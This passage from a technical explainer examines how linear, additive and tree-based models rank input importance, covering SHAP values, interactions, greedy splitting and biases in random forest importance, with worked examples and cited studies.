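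Suppose that $y=x^2$ and that $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The best-fitting line is flat, at a height of 1/3, so a linear model gives $x$ no importance even though $x$ completely determines $y$. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 instead, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and explains 94% of the variance, although the relationship between $x$ and $y$ is the same. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes a regression slope as the average slope of the lines through all pairs of cases, with more weight on pairs that are far apart. On the symmetric range, every pair with a rising line has a mirror image with an equally steep falling line, so the slopes cancel.

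Collecting more data does not help, because each new sample from the symmetric range will give nearly the same flat line, and the added data will shrink the margin of error around it. *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (Vowels, 2020) argues that replications and larger samples can even entrench a wrong conclusion of this kind.

Nonlinearity also affects how certain a linear ranking is. Different samples of the same curve give different fitted lines even without noise, so the textbook standard errors can be too small or too large. Buja and colleagues regressed homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six measures of demographics and building use. Many analysts would rank such inputs by t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. With the textbook standard errors, the percentage of industrial use ranked second, with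 a t-value of 2.82. With standard errors that remain valid under nonlinearity and uneven noise, its t-value fell to 1.53. The t-value of median income rose from 0.98 to 1.70 in absolute value, so industrial use fell to fourth, behind vacancy, commercial use and median income.

### The linear SHAP formula

The SHAP values of a linear model follow directly from their definition. Take $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$ with independent inputs. When only the inputs in $S$ are known, the expected prediction is

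$$v(S)=b+\sum_{k\in S}w_kx_k+\sum_{k\notin S}w_k\,E[x_k].$$

Revealing input $j$ replaces $w_jE[x_j]$ with $w_jx_j$ and changes nothing else. The prediction therefore moves by the same amount whichever inputs came before, and averaging over orders has no effect:

$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-E[x_j]).$$

Lundberg and Lee state this result with $b$ as the starting point of the explanation. This is correct when every input has a mean of zero, but in general the starting point is the average prediction, $b+\sum_k w_kE[x_k]$.

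This formula has one weight per input, so an extra unit of $x_j$ always adds $w_j$, whatever the values of $x_j$ and the other inputs. SHAP can't recover a curve or an interaction that the linear model doesn't capture.

Global SHAP importance for a linear model is therefore $|w_j|$ times the average distance of $x_j$ from its mean, whereas the standardised coefficient uses the standard deviation. The two usually give similar rankings, but they can differ for rare conditions. Suppose that 2% of patients have a condition that adds 5 points to a risk score, and 50% of patients have another that adds 1 point. The rare condition ranks first by standardised coefficient (0.70 against 0.50), but the common one ranks first by global SHAP importance (0.50 against 0.20).

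The same derivation works for an additive model, with each curve in place of a weight times an input:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-E[f_j(x_j)].$$

This expression now accounts for curvature. Its average absolute value is also the importance score proposed with neural additive models, which learn each curve with a small neural network. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) mentions both this score and one based on the variance of each curve. Neither score can reflect interactions, because the model contains none.

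### One table, three rankings

A small example with a known truth shows how much this can matter. Four independent inputs are each uniform between −1 and 1, and

$$y=x_1+3x_2^2+4x_3x_4.$$

Because the inputs are independent and the three terms have no correlation with each other, the variance of $y$ is the sum of their variances. A single input has variance 1/3, its square has variance $1/5-1/9=4/45$, and the product of two inputs has variance 1/9. The three terms therefore contribute

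$$\tfrac13=0.333,\qquad 9\cdot\tfrac{4}{45}=0.8,\qquad 16\cdot\tfrac19=1.778,$$

for a total of 2.911.

With independent inputs, each coefficient of the best linear model is the covariance of the input with $y$ divided by the input's variance. The coefficient of $x_1$ is 1. For $x_2$ the covariance is $3E[x_2^3]$, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. For $x_3$ it is $4E[x_3^2]E[x_4]$, which is zero because $x_4$ averages zero, and by symmetry the covariance for $x_4$ is also zero. The best linear model is therefore $1+x_1$, which explains 11% of the variance and uses only the input that matters least.

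In the best additive model, the curve for each input follows the average outcome at each of that input's values. The curve for $x_2$ is the full parabola. The interaction averages $4x_3E[x_4]=0$ at any value of $x_3$, and the same holds for $x_4$, so the curves for both inputs are flat. The additive model explains 39% of the variance and ranks $x_2$ first, $x_1$ second and the other two last.

A model that allows interactions can fit the outcome exactly. The interaction accounts for 61% of the variance, and splitting that variance equally between $x_3$ and $x_4$ gives each 0.889, which puts them at the top of the ranking.

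| Model | Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Share of variance | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | Share of variance | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| With interactions | Share of variance | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Linear | Global SHAP importance | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Additive | Global SHAP importance | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| With interactions | Global SHAP importance | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

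Global SHAP importance ranks a different input first for the last model. $x_2$ scores 0.77 and the other three tie at 0.5, even though the model is exactly right. SHAP gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ half of the interaction each, or $2x_3x_4$. Halving a contribution cuts its variance to a quarter, so each half has a variance of only 0.444. The rest of the interaction's variance comes from the covariance between the two halves, which a score computed for one input at a time leaves out. Permutation importance and leave-one-out importance put $x_3$ and $x_4$ well ahead, because losing either input destroys the whole interaction.

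Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP values are a sufficient description only for functions without interactions. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_3$ both score 0.5, although $x_1$ has the same effect in every case and the effect of $x_3$ changes sign with $x_4$.

The linear model's score of 11% is far enough below 100% to reveal its poor fit here, but in real tables noise can hide the gap. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the outcome gives the three models typical prediction errors of 5.25, 5.17 and 5.00. Many people would call those about equally accurate, but each model's ranking is the same as before.

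### When the inputs are not centred on zero

The results in this example depend heavily on the range of the inputs. If all four are uniform between 0 and 1 and the formula stays the same, the linear coefficients are 1, 3, 2 and 2. The linear model explains 90% of the variance and the additive model 93%. The pure interaction, the part that no sum of curves can reproduce, falls from 61% to 7% of the variance. All three models rank $x_2$ first, then $x_3$ and $x_4$ tied, then $x_1$.

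This happens because $x_4$ is now always positive, so raising $x_3$ always raises the outcome, and a straight line captures most of that effect. Many real inputs, such as weights, prices and concentrations, can't be negative, so the symmetric version is close to a worst case. Rankings are most likely to differ where an effect reverses within the range of the data, as with body temperature or blood pressure, where both low and high values are dangerous.

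Subtracting a constant from a column changes only the intercept in an ordinary linear model. In a linear model with a product term, it also changes the coefficients, although the predictions stay the same. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) predicts reading scores from maths and social studies scores. Without a product term, the coefficients are 0.50 for maths and 0.35 for social studies. With a product term, they are −0.11 and −0.22, and neither is statistically significant. With the product term and both columns centred on their means, they are 0.48 and 0.37. Ranked by the absolute size of the coefficients, maths comes first in the first and third models, and social studies comes first in the second.

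The coefficient of maths in the second version describes the effect of maths for a student whose social studies score is zero, and probably no such student exists. The textbook recommends the average effect over all cases instead, which does not depend on the centring. Additive models that include pairs of inputs have the same problem, because a term for a pair can absorb the effects of the single inputs. On the 0-to-1 range, one can write the interaction in the example as a single pair term, $4x_3x_4$, or as

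$$2x_3+2x_4-1+4\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_4-\tfrac12\big).$$

$x_3$ has no effect of its own in the first version but a substantial one in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual remedy of requiring every term to average to zero over each of its inputs. Only the second version meets this requirement.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of the outcome. The same textbook simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of $y$ is a sum of two inputs and noise. A regression for $\log y$ shows no interaction, but a regression for $y$ gives the product term a coefficient of 7.4, larger than either input's coefficient. A model that seems too simple for a dataset may therefore only need a different outcome scale.

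### Credit for inputs that have no effect

The four inputs in the example are independent. In real tables inputs are correlated, and a linear model can then also assign importance to inputs that don't affect the outcome. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Explainable AI for Trees*, using health records of 14,407 people with 79 inputs. They kept the real inputs but simulated the outcome, so that the risk of death depended only on age and body mass index. The effect of age stayed linear, while the effect of body mass index changed from linear to U-shaped in eleven steps.

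At each step they trained boosted trees and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, then added up the absolute SHAP values of the 77 irrelevant inputs. The trees gave these inputs essentially no credit at any step, while the logistic regression gave them more credit as the U shape became stronger. Some of the irrelevant inputs have a curved relationship with age or body mass index, so a weighted sum of them can approximate part of the curve that the logistic regression can't fit with the two true inputs alone. Using them made the logistic regression slightly more accurate than one with only the two true inputs.

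The logistic regression was more accurate than the trees when the relationship was close to a straight line and less accurate when it was strongly curved. At some degree of curvature in between, they were equally accurate, so an analyst comparing test scores would have had no reason to prefer the trees, even though only the trees ranked the inputs correctly. The simulation favours the trees in one respect, because Lundberg and colleagues trained the models on exact probabilities rather than random yes-or-no outcomes, and a curve is easier to find without noise.

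### Additive models that disagree with each other

Replacing straight lines with curves solves the problem of curvature in principle, but an analyst must still choose a method for learning the curves, and each method has its own inductive bias. In the most thorough comparison, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained nine kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) on ten tables with a yes-or-no outcome. The tables came mostly from medicine, finance and criminal justice, and had between 457 and 284,807 cases and between 6 and 57 inputs.

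The traditional method builds each curve from splines, which are polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The fused lasso gives every value of an input its own level and penalises differences between neighbouring levels, so its curves are mostly flat, with a few jumps. The explainable boosting machine uses small trees, each restricted to one input. It cycles through the inputs repeatedly, and each new tree makes a small correction to the remaining errors. An input's curve is the sum of its trees, which is a step function. Because the cycle includes every input, weaker inputs receive some of the credit.

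Chang and colleagues also built a "best-first" version, which adds each new tree to whichever input reduces the error most, as ordinary boosting does. They trained two more models with XGBoost, limited to one split per tree. The last three were logistic regression and two crude variants that first cut each input into bins.

The accuracy measure here is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Four of the methods (the explainable boosting machine, one-split XGBoost, splines and the fused lasso) had average AUCs within 0.2 points of each other.

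| Method | Average AUC (%) | Spread of credit | Worst-case recovery of the true curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 86.6 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Best-first version | 86.2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| One-split XGBoost | 86.6 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Splines | 86.5 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Fused lasso | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| XGBoost with interactions | 86.6 | | |
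| Random forest | 85.5 | | |

The third column measures how many inputs a model needs. Chang and colleagues removed all the curves from a trained model and put them back one at a time, choosing the most useful remaining curve at each step. They recorded how fast the error fell. A score near 0 means the drop in error comes from one or two inputs, and a score near 50 means it is spread evenly across all the inputs. All the averages fall between 16 and 22, so even the "dense" models rely mainly on a few inputs. The methods differ more in how they treat the weaker inputs.

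Race is one of those weaker inputs in COMPAS, the table of criminal records from the previous section. The best-first model shows almost no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while splines and the fused lasso show a strong one. The three models' AUCs are between 74.2 and 74.5%, a smaller spread than the roughly 1.5 points by which a single method's AUC varies between training runs. Test accuracy can't show which estimate is right, since removing the race column raised the explainable boosting machine's error by only 0.1%. The models also disagree about length of stay, which has no effect in the fused lasso but steeply increases the predicted risk in splines. Depending on the method, either race or length of stay could come last or fairly high in a ranking of the six inputs.

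Chang and colleagues think that the best-first model captures the differences between racial groups through stronger inputs that correlate with race. They prefer dense models for finding bias in data, since a sparse model can hide it. They add that sparse models make larger errors for small groups. The COMPAS figures are weak support for this, because the largest increase in error (6.5%) was for a group of 31 Asian defendants, and the error fell for the 11 Native American defendants. The census table is better evidence, because the best-first model's error there was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category.

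Some sparse methods have an explicit rule for this kind of choice. Tay and Tibshirani (2020), in *Reluctant generalized additive modeling*, note that a method must often attribute a pattern to either a straight line in one input or a curve in another, and they prefer the line. Their method fits a lasso, builds curves only from what the lasso leaves unexplained, shrinks the curves, and then runs a second lasso on lines and curves together. The amount of shrinking is adjustable, and in their simulations a setting below 0.5 usually left no curves. A faster variant builds curves only for the inputs the first lasso selected. On the four-input table above, that variant would normally miss $x_2$, whose best straight line is flat, and its ranking would look like the linear model's.

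### Smooth curves, jumps and the limits of the evidence

Chang and colleagues' medical examples show that smooth models can misrepresent sudden changes in risk. In a table of 24,508 intensive care patients, one input measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The explainable boosting machine and the fused lasso both show the drop. The spline's curve cannot change that abruptly, so it spreads the drop over a range from about 300 to 600 and underestimates the risk of other patients in that range.

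In the same table, risk rises with systolic blood pressure, but the tree-based curves dip near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to treatment thresholds, where doctors step up care, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below. Splines and the fused lasso smooth out the dips.

Their own later experiment casts some doubt on this reading. To test the methods against a known truth, they kept the real inputs and replaced the outcomes with ones generated by five kinds of fitted additive model (the explainable boosting machine, one-split XGBoost, splines, the fused lasso and logistic regression). They then checked how closely each method recovered the generator's curves. Methods tended to do best on data generated by their own kind of model. For blood pressure, splines and the fused lasso each recovered their own curve well and the other's badly. Even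 when the true curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based methods learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. The medical explanation may well be right, but a dip in a tree-based curve is not enough to establish it.

The last column of the table summarises this experiment. On each dataset, recovery is scaled from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best, and the column averages each method's lowest score across the five generators. The highest averages are only a little above 50, so no method did well with every generator. Logistic regression did best on the breast cancer dataset but scored 0 on three others. Splines had the largest gap between their rank for accuracy and their rank for recovering the true curves, so their test scores are the least reliable guide to their explanations.

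Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based additive models, based on the sum of each method's ranks on six criteria. The explainable boosting machine comes first, narrowly ahead of one-split XGBoost. Two of the criteria favor methods that spread credit widely and detect local jumps, but whether those traits are useful depends on the dataset. Without those two criteria, one-split XGBoost comes first, the fused lasso second and the explainable boosting machine third. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study very small datasets, where a preference for smooth curves can make up for a lack of data.

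Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the warning but does little to settle which method is best. Zhang and colleagues repeat the finding that overly smooth curves miss sharp jumps, and add that correlated inputs let additive models that use different inputs reach nearly the same error. They conclude that experts should see several good models rather than one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, notes that sparsity can hide complex relationships and smoothness can hide real discontinuities.

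The explainable boosting machine has become a standard tool. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for generating biological hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, fits one with ten inputs and no interactions. It advises users to check how many sequences support each change in a curve, which is sensible given the false jumps at 175 and 225. *FlagGAM* (2026), an additive model built from learned rules, similarly cautions that its thresholds may reflect measurement artefacts or sampling and need checking by experts before anyone treats them as diagnostic.

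### The case for additive models

The four-input example makes additive models look worse than they usually are. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, the best additive model matched or beat both models with interactions, a random forest and XGBoost with trees of depth three, on seven of the ten tables. That count favors the additive models, because it uses the best of nine methods, chosen after seeing the results, and the two competitors were not the strongest possible. Even so, the explainable boosting machine alone had the same average AUC as XGBoost with interactions. The clearest exception was the intensive care table, where the random forest reached an AUC of 86.0% and no additive model exceeded 83.5%.

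Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, measured more directly how much interactions add. They trained networks that could use single inputs only, then pairs, then triples, then groups of five, and compared their errors:

| Table | Single inputs | Pairs | Triples | Groups of five | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
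| Energy use of appliances | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |

For appliances, the purely additive network had the lowest test error of all the models tried, including every version with interactions. For bicycles, most of the gain from adding interactions comes from one pair of inputs, the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days, demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and on other days it stays steady through the afternoon. An additive model has to use a single curve for the hour on both kinds of day. The unrestricted network could represent this interaction but mostly failed to learn it, since its error was about as high as the additive network's.

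Additive models do well on small tables partly because interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs divide the cases into four equal groups. The effect of one input is a difference between two halves of the table, whereas the interaction is a difference between two differences, each between two quarters. The interaction estimate has four times the variance, so finding an interaction as large as a single effect takes about four times as many cases. With few cases, a model that looks for interactions will often find ones that aren't there. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly judges that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate.

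Purely linear models are riskier. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression with XGBoost on seven tables using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost on three tables, trailed by 0.15 on a fourth, and trailed by 0.41 to 0.62 on the other three. A linear ranking might be almost complete on the first three tables, but on the last three it describes a model that failed to capture most of the learnable signal.

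In their 2025 paper, Enouen and Liu turn such comparisons into a test. They argue that analysts can generally trust SHAP explanations of a complex model if an additive model can match it, and should be wary if it can't. One version of the test compares the two models' accuracy on the outcome, but it can fail when the outcome is noisy. In the four-input example with noise, the additive model's typical error was only about 3% higher than the perfect model's, which looks like a match, even though the additive model left out both inputs of the largest term. The other version trains the additive model to reproduce the complex model's predictions, which contain much less noise than the outcomes. In the example, the additive model would reproduce only 39% of the variance in those predictions.

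## How do tree ensembles find interactions and share out the credit?

Decision trees can represent the interactions that additive models leave out. Whether training finds an interaction, and which input gets the credit for it, depends on the order of the splits.

### One split at a time

Training starts with all the cases in one group. For every input and every threshold, the algorithm computes how much a split there would reduce the variance of the outcome,

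$$\Delta=\text{Var}(t)-\frac{n_L}{n}\text{Var}(t_L)-\frac{n_R}{n}\text{Var}(t_R)=\frac{n_Ln_R}{n^2}(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2,$$

where the group $t$ has $n$ cases, of which $n_L$ go left and $n_R$ go right. The second form means that a split gains more when the average outcomes on its two sides are further apart. The algorithm makes the best split, repeats the search inside each new group, and never revises an earlier split. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, trace the main weakness of this procedure to the fact that each search compares the outcome with one input at a time.

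A tree can represent an interaction when it splits on one feature and then on another. Suppose the first split is on $x_1$, and only the group with high $x_1$ then splits on $x_2$. The effect of $x_2$ depends on $x_1$. If both groups split on $x_2$ at the same threshold and their averages move by the same amount, the effects add up and there is no interaction.

A leaf at depth $D$ has at most $D$ conditions on the path above it, so a tree of that depth can model interactions among at most $D$ inputs. Adding more trees doesn't raise this limit, which is why boosted trees with one split each form an additive model. XGBoost limits trees to six levels by default. Forests usually grow their trees until the leaves are tiny, which takes about ten levels for 1,000 cases if the splits are fairly even.

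### When both inputs must be 1

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the outcome be 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the first fever and cough table in different units. The variance of the outcome is 0.1875. A first split on $x_1$ produces groups with average outcomes of 0 and 0.5 and gains $\tfrac14\cdot 0.5^2=0.0625$. A split on $x_2$ would gain the same, so which one comes first is random. If $x_1$ comes first, the group with $x_1=1$ then splits on $x_2$ into averages of 0 and 1. That gains 0.25 within the group, or 0.125 over the whole table, because the group contains half the cases.

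The lower input gets twice the credit, although the function treats the two alike. To see why, write $s_j=2x_j-1$, so that each $s_j$ is −1 or 1:

$$y=\tfrac14+\tfrac14s_1+\tfrac14s_2+\tfrac14s_1s_2.$$

Each of the last three terms has a variance of 0.0625. The first split accounts for only the separate effect of $x_1$, and the second accounts for the separate effect of $x_2$ and the whole interaction.

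SHAP values avoid the problem by averaging over both orders, so each input gets 0.375 when both are 1. Lundberg and colleagues compare this with the Saabas method, an older way to explain single predictions that follows only the order of the splits. It would give the upper input 0.25 and the lower one 0.5.

Random forests can correct some of this without SHAP. If each split can use only one randomly drawn input, half the trees start with $x_1$ and half with $x_2$, and the average gain is 0.094 for each. The same randomness corrects the ranking in the second fever and cough table, where a single tree gave cough 625 and fever 800 even though cough matters more. Averaged over both orders, the gains are 825 for cough and 600 for fever. If every split can use either input, nearly every tree starts with cough and the wrong ranking remains. Boosting normally offers every input at every split, so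 it has the same problem.

### When exactly one input must be 1

Now let the outcome be 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, which gives it a variance of 0.25. After a first split on either input, both groups still have an average of 0.5, so the gain is zero. The second level of splits separates the outcomes perfectly, for a gain of the full 0.25.

| | Both are 1 | Exactly one is 1 |
|---|---|---|
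| Impurity gain, upper input | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Impurity gain, lower input | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance, each input | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Global SHAP importance, each input | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Global SHAP importance gives both inputs equal credit, but it is the same for the two functions. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues also introduced, separate an input's own effect from its half of the interaction. In the first function, when both inputs are 1, each input's 0.375 consists of 0.25 for its own effect and 0.125 for the interaction. In the second function, the inputs have no effects of their own, so all the credit comes from the interaction.

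These scores apply only if the tree has found the rule. In a finite table, every input has a small accidental gain, and at the first split $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no advantage over an irrelevant input. If there are many irrelevant inputs, one of them will probably have the largest accidental gain. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) proves that, in an example of this kind, a greedy tree splits first on an irrelevant input, while a method that looks two splits ahead recovers the rule exactly.

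Greedy splitting does little damage when there are no irrelevant inputs. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) analyses a version with two continuous inputs, in which the outcome depends on whether exactly one of them is above one half. The first greedy split falls at a random place, but the splits below it fall on the other input at exactly one half. A third level can then correct the first, so the tree needs only one more level than the best possible tree.

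Tan and colleagues show how quickly this gets worse as inputs are added. With 1,000 cases and independent yes-or-no inputs, the chance that the path to a given case's leaf ever uses $x_1$ or $x_2$ is at most 24% for 100 inputs and 2.4% for 1,000 inputs. The number of cases that greedy trees, and forests made of them, need to learn this function grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The same paper describes which interactions greedy trees can learn. The test is whether the function, written as a sum of products as above, has terms that can be listed so that each one brings in at most one new input. "Both are 1" passes, because its terms bring in $s_1$, then $s_2$, then nothing new. "Exactly one is 1" fails, because its only term brings in two inputs at once. If a function passes and its coefficients don't happen to cancel, the number of cases the tree needs grows only with the logarithm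 of the number of inputs. The tree also needs more cases when the separate effect that leads to an interaction is small. If that effect has size $\alpha$, the tree needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ cases, so halving the effect quadruples this minimum.

### How often forests and boosting miss an interaction

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses the same decomposition to reinterpret an earlier simulation of genetic data, which had led to the conclusion that forests are poor at learning interactions. Once separated from the individual effects, the simulated interactions were equally strong, but the individual effects differed by up to a factor of three. Forests were better at recovering interactions between inputs with strong individual effects.

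In *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) found that drawing a few random candidate inputs at each split often doesn't help with the hard cases, even though it sometimes leaves a split with only $x_1$ and irrelevant inputs to choose from. They simulated six independent inputs, uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is the sum of $x_3$ to $x_6$, plus $10(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$ and some noise, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ act only through their interaction.

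The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ accounts for about two-thirds of the variance that a model could explain. Ordinary forests did best when every split could use all six inputs, but even then their error with a million cases was larger than that of two modified forests with 5,000. With 500 cases and tuned settings, the average squared error was 0.52 for ordinary forests, against 0.15 and 0.20 for the modified ones. The ordinary forests were not much better than a model that fitted the last four inputs perfectly and ignored the interaction, which would have an error of 0.69. Blum and colleagues did not compare importance scores, but a ranking from an ordinary forest would probably understate $x_1$ and $x_2$.

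One of the modified methods, Interaction Forests, can split on two inputs at once, for example by putting cases with both values high or both low on the same side. The other method splits a group at random, then splits the resulting groups greedily, and keeps the best of several such attempts. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) takes a related approach for single trees. It proves that on some tables its lookahead method is almost always right, while a greedy tree does barely better than chance.

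Boosting can also find the interaction another way. Its first trees remove the separate effects of $x_3$ to $x_6$ from the errors, after which $x_1$ and $x_2$ compete only with chance gains from the other inputs. Any tree that happens to split on $x_1$ can then split on $x_2$ for a large gain. With six inputs this should happen soon, but with thousands of irrelevant inputs training may stop before it does.

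Exact cancellation is rare in real tables. If the two inputs in the "exactly one" example each equal 1 in 30% of cases instead of half, the first split removes 0.034 of the total variance of 0.244, which is detectable in a moderately large table. The input used lower in the tree still gets the remaining 0.21, about six times as much credit.

### Steps, slopes and edges

Each leaf predicts one average, so a tree's prediction is a series of steps. One split can capture a sudden jump completely, but a straight slope takes many splits to approximate. For an outcome that rises evenly with one input, the first split explains 75% of the variance, four equal steps explain 94%, and ten explain 99%. With five such inputs added together, a single tree needs $4^5=1{,}024$ leaves to reach 94%. Boosting needs fewer leaves because it can use separate small trees for separate inputs. Averaging many trees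 with different thresholds also smooths the steps.

If two inputs explain the same share of the variance, one through a jump and the other through a slope, the first split on the jump gains a third more than the first split on the slope. In a shallow tree or a small dataset, where splits run out early, the input with the slope can get too little credit and rank lower.

Averaging also pulls predictions inwards at the edges of the data. If four equal steps approximate a slope from 0 to 1, the highest prediction is 0.875, and the most extreme case has a SHAP value of 0.375 instead of 0.5. Global SHAP importance stays at 0.25, because the steps overstate the contributions of other cases by the same total amount. Edge effects therefore matter more when explaining a prediction for an unusual patient or loan applicant than when ranking features over the whole table.

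### A preference for inputs with many values

A yes-or-no input can split a group in only one way. A continuous input with $n$ distinct values has $n-1$ possible thresholds, and an unordered input with $k$ categories can be divided in $2^{k-1}-1$ ways, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. The algorithm takes the best available split, so an input with many possible splits is more likely to produce a large gain by luck.

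In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated tables of 120 cases with five inputs, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In their first experiment, the outcome was a coin toss unrelated to any input. Across 1,000 tables, standard forests gave the highest impurity importance to the continuous input and the inputs with many categories.

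In the second experiment, only the two-category input mattered. Even when a positive outcome had a 30% chance in one category and a 70% chance in the other, impurity importance failed to pick this input out. Permutation importance did better, since it averaged about zero for the irrelevant inputs. But it varied more from table to table for inputs with many categories, so one of them could come first by accident. The table gives the share of runs in which permutation importance ranked the right input first:

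| Chance of a positive outcome in the two categories | Standard forest | Conditional forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

In the first row, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five inputs at random. To correct the bias, Strobl and colleagues propose a conditional forest. At each split, it first tests which input is associated with the outcome, allowing for the number of categories, and then looks for the best way to divide that input. Each tree also uses a sample without repeated cases, because repeats exaggerate accidental associations. In the easiest setting, the bias also reduced accuracy. The standard forest had an error rate of 40%, compared with 34% for the conditional forest and a best possible rate of 30%.

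In the main example in *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026), the outcome is the sum of a continuous input, a binary input and noise, each with a variance of 1. The two inputs matter equally, but in fully grown trees on large datasets, the continuous input's share of the impurity importance approaches 2/3 and the binary input's approaches 1/3. A path can split on the binary input only once, so every other split uses the continuous input, which gets credit for its own effect and for fitting the noise.

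SHAP doesn't remove this bias, because it explains the fitted trees, including the splits that fit noise. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) found that a forest trained on Titanic passenger data gave SHAP credit to passenger ID numbers. The bias may also have affected the results of the freight study, where tree models gave most of the credit to four numerical inputs and little to 43 yes-or-no columns. It can't fully explain those results, since the largest neural network showed a similar pattern and the trees predicted best.

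### Why forests spread credit and boosting concentrates it

Even when all the inputs are independent and have equally many values, forests and boosting can share out credit differently. One reason is that forests usually consider only a random subset of the inputs at each split. With 25 inputs, of which two are informative, and five candidates per split, 63% of splits have no informative candidate. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that noise inputs enter the trees this way. The other reason is that forests usually have deeper trees with smaller leaves than boosting does. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) shows that the possible bias in impurity importance grows as the leaves get smaller, and finds in simulations that the bias in SHAP also grows with depth.

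Boosting never changes the trees it has already added, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains. Suppose the outcome is $3s_1+s_2$ for two balanced inputs, each tree has one split, and each tree removes 10% of the effect it finds. The first eleven trees all split on $s_1$, because its remaining effect is still larger than $s_2$'s. If training stopped there, $s_2$ would get no credit. In practice training lasts much longer, but inputs whose effects are barely larger than the noise can still get none.

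Li and Melikechi found a similar pattern in real tables. They added a shuffled copy of every input to seven tables and counted how many of these useless copies a selection procedure accepted. In a chemistry table with 41 real inputs, it accepted 14.7 copies on average with forest importances and only 0.6 with XGBoost importances. In a thyroid table, it accepted 9.8 and 2.7. But most of the accepted copies were continuous, and after a correction for the bias toward inputs with many values, the procedure accepted almost none with forest importances. Much of the apparent spread therefore came from that bias, not from the way forests average their trees.

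### Corrections to forest importance

The correction Li and Melikechi used is very simple. Before training, they add a tiny random number to each value of every categorical input, small enough that the categories stay distinct. All inputs then have the same number of possible splits. Prediction errors on 51 tables were essentially unchanged. To test the rankings, they simulated tables with 200 cases and 50 inputs, half of them binary, of which ten mattered. The scores below are the chance that a relevant input ranks above an irrelevant one:

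| Method | Independent inputs, linear effects | Independent inputs, curved effects | Correlated inputs, linear effects | Correlated inputs, curved effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Random forest with added noise | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Forest scored on unused cases | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Conditional forest | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
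| XGBoost | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| XGBoost with added noise | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The score in the third row uses the cases that each tree in a forest leaves out. Recomputing the gains on those cases exposes splits that fitted noise, since such splits usually gain nothing on new data. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer another corrected impurity score that does not favour inputs with many categories and is almost as fast to compute as the original. Corrected forests ranked the inputs better than XGBoost in most of these settings, so concentrated credit is not necessarily more accurate.

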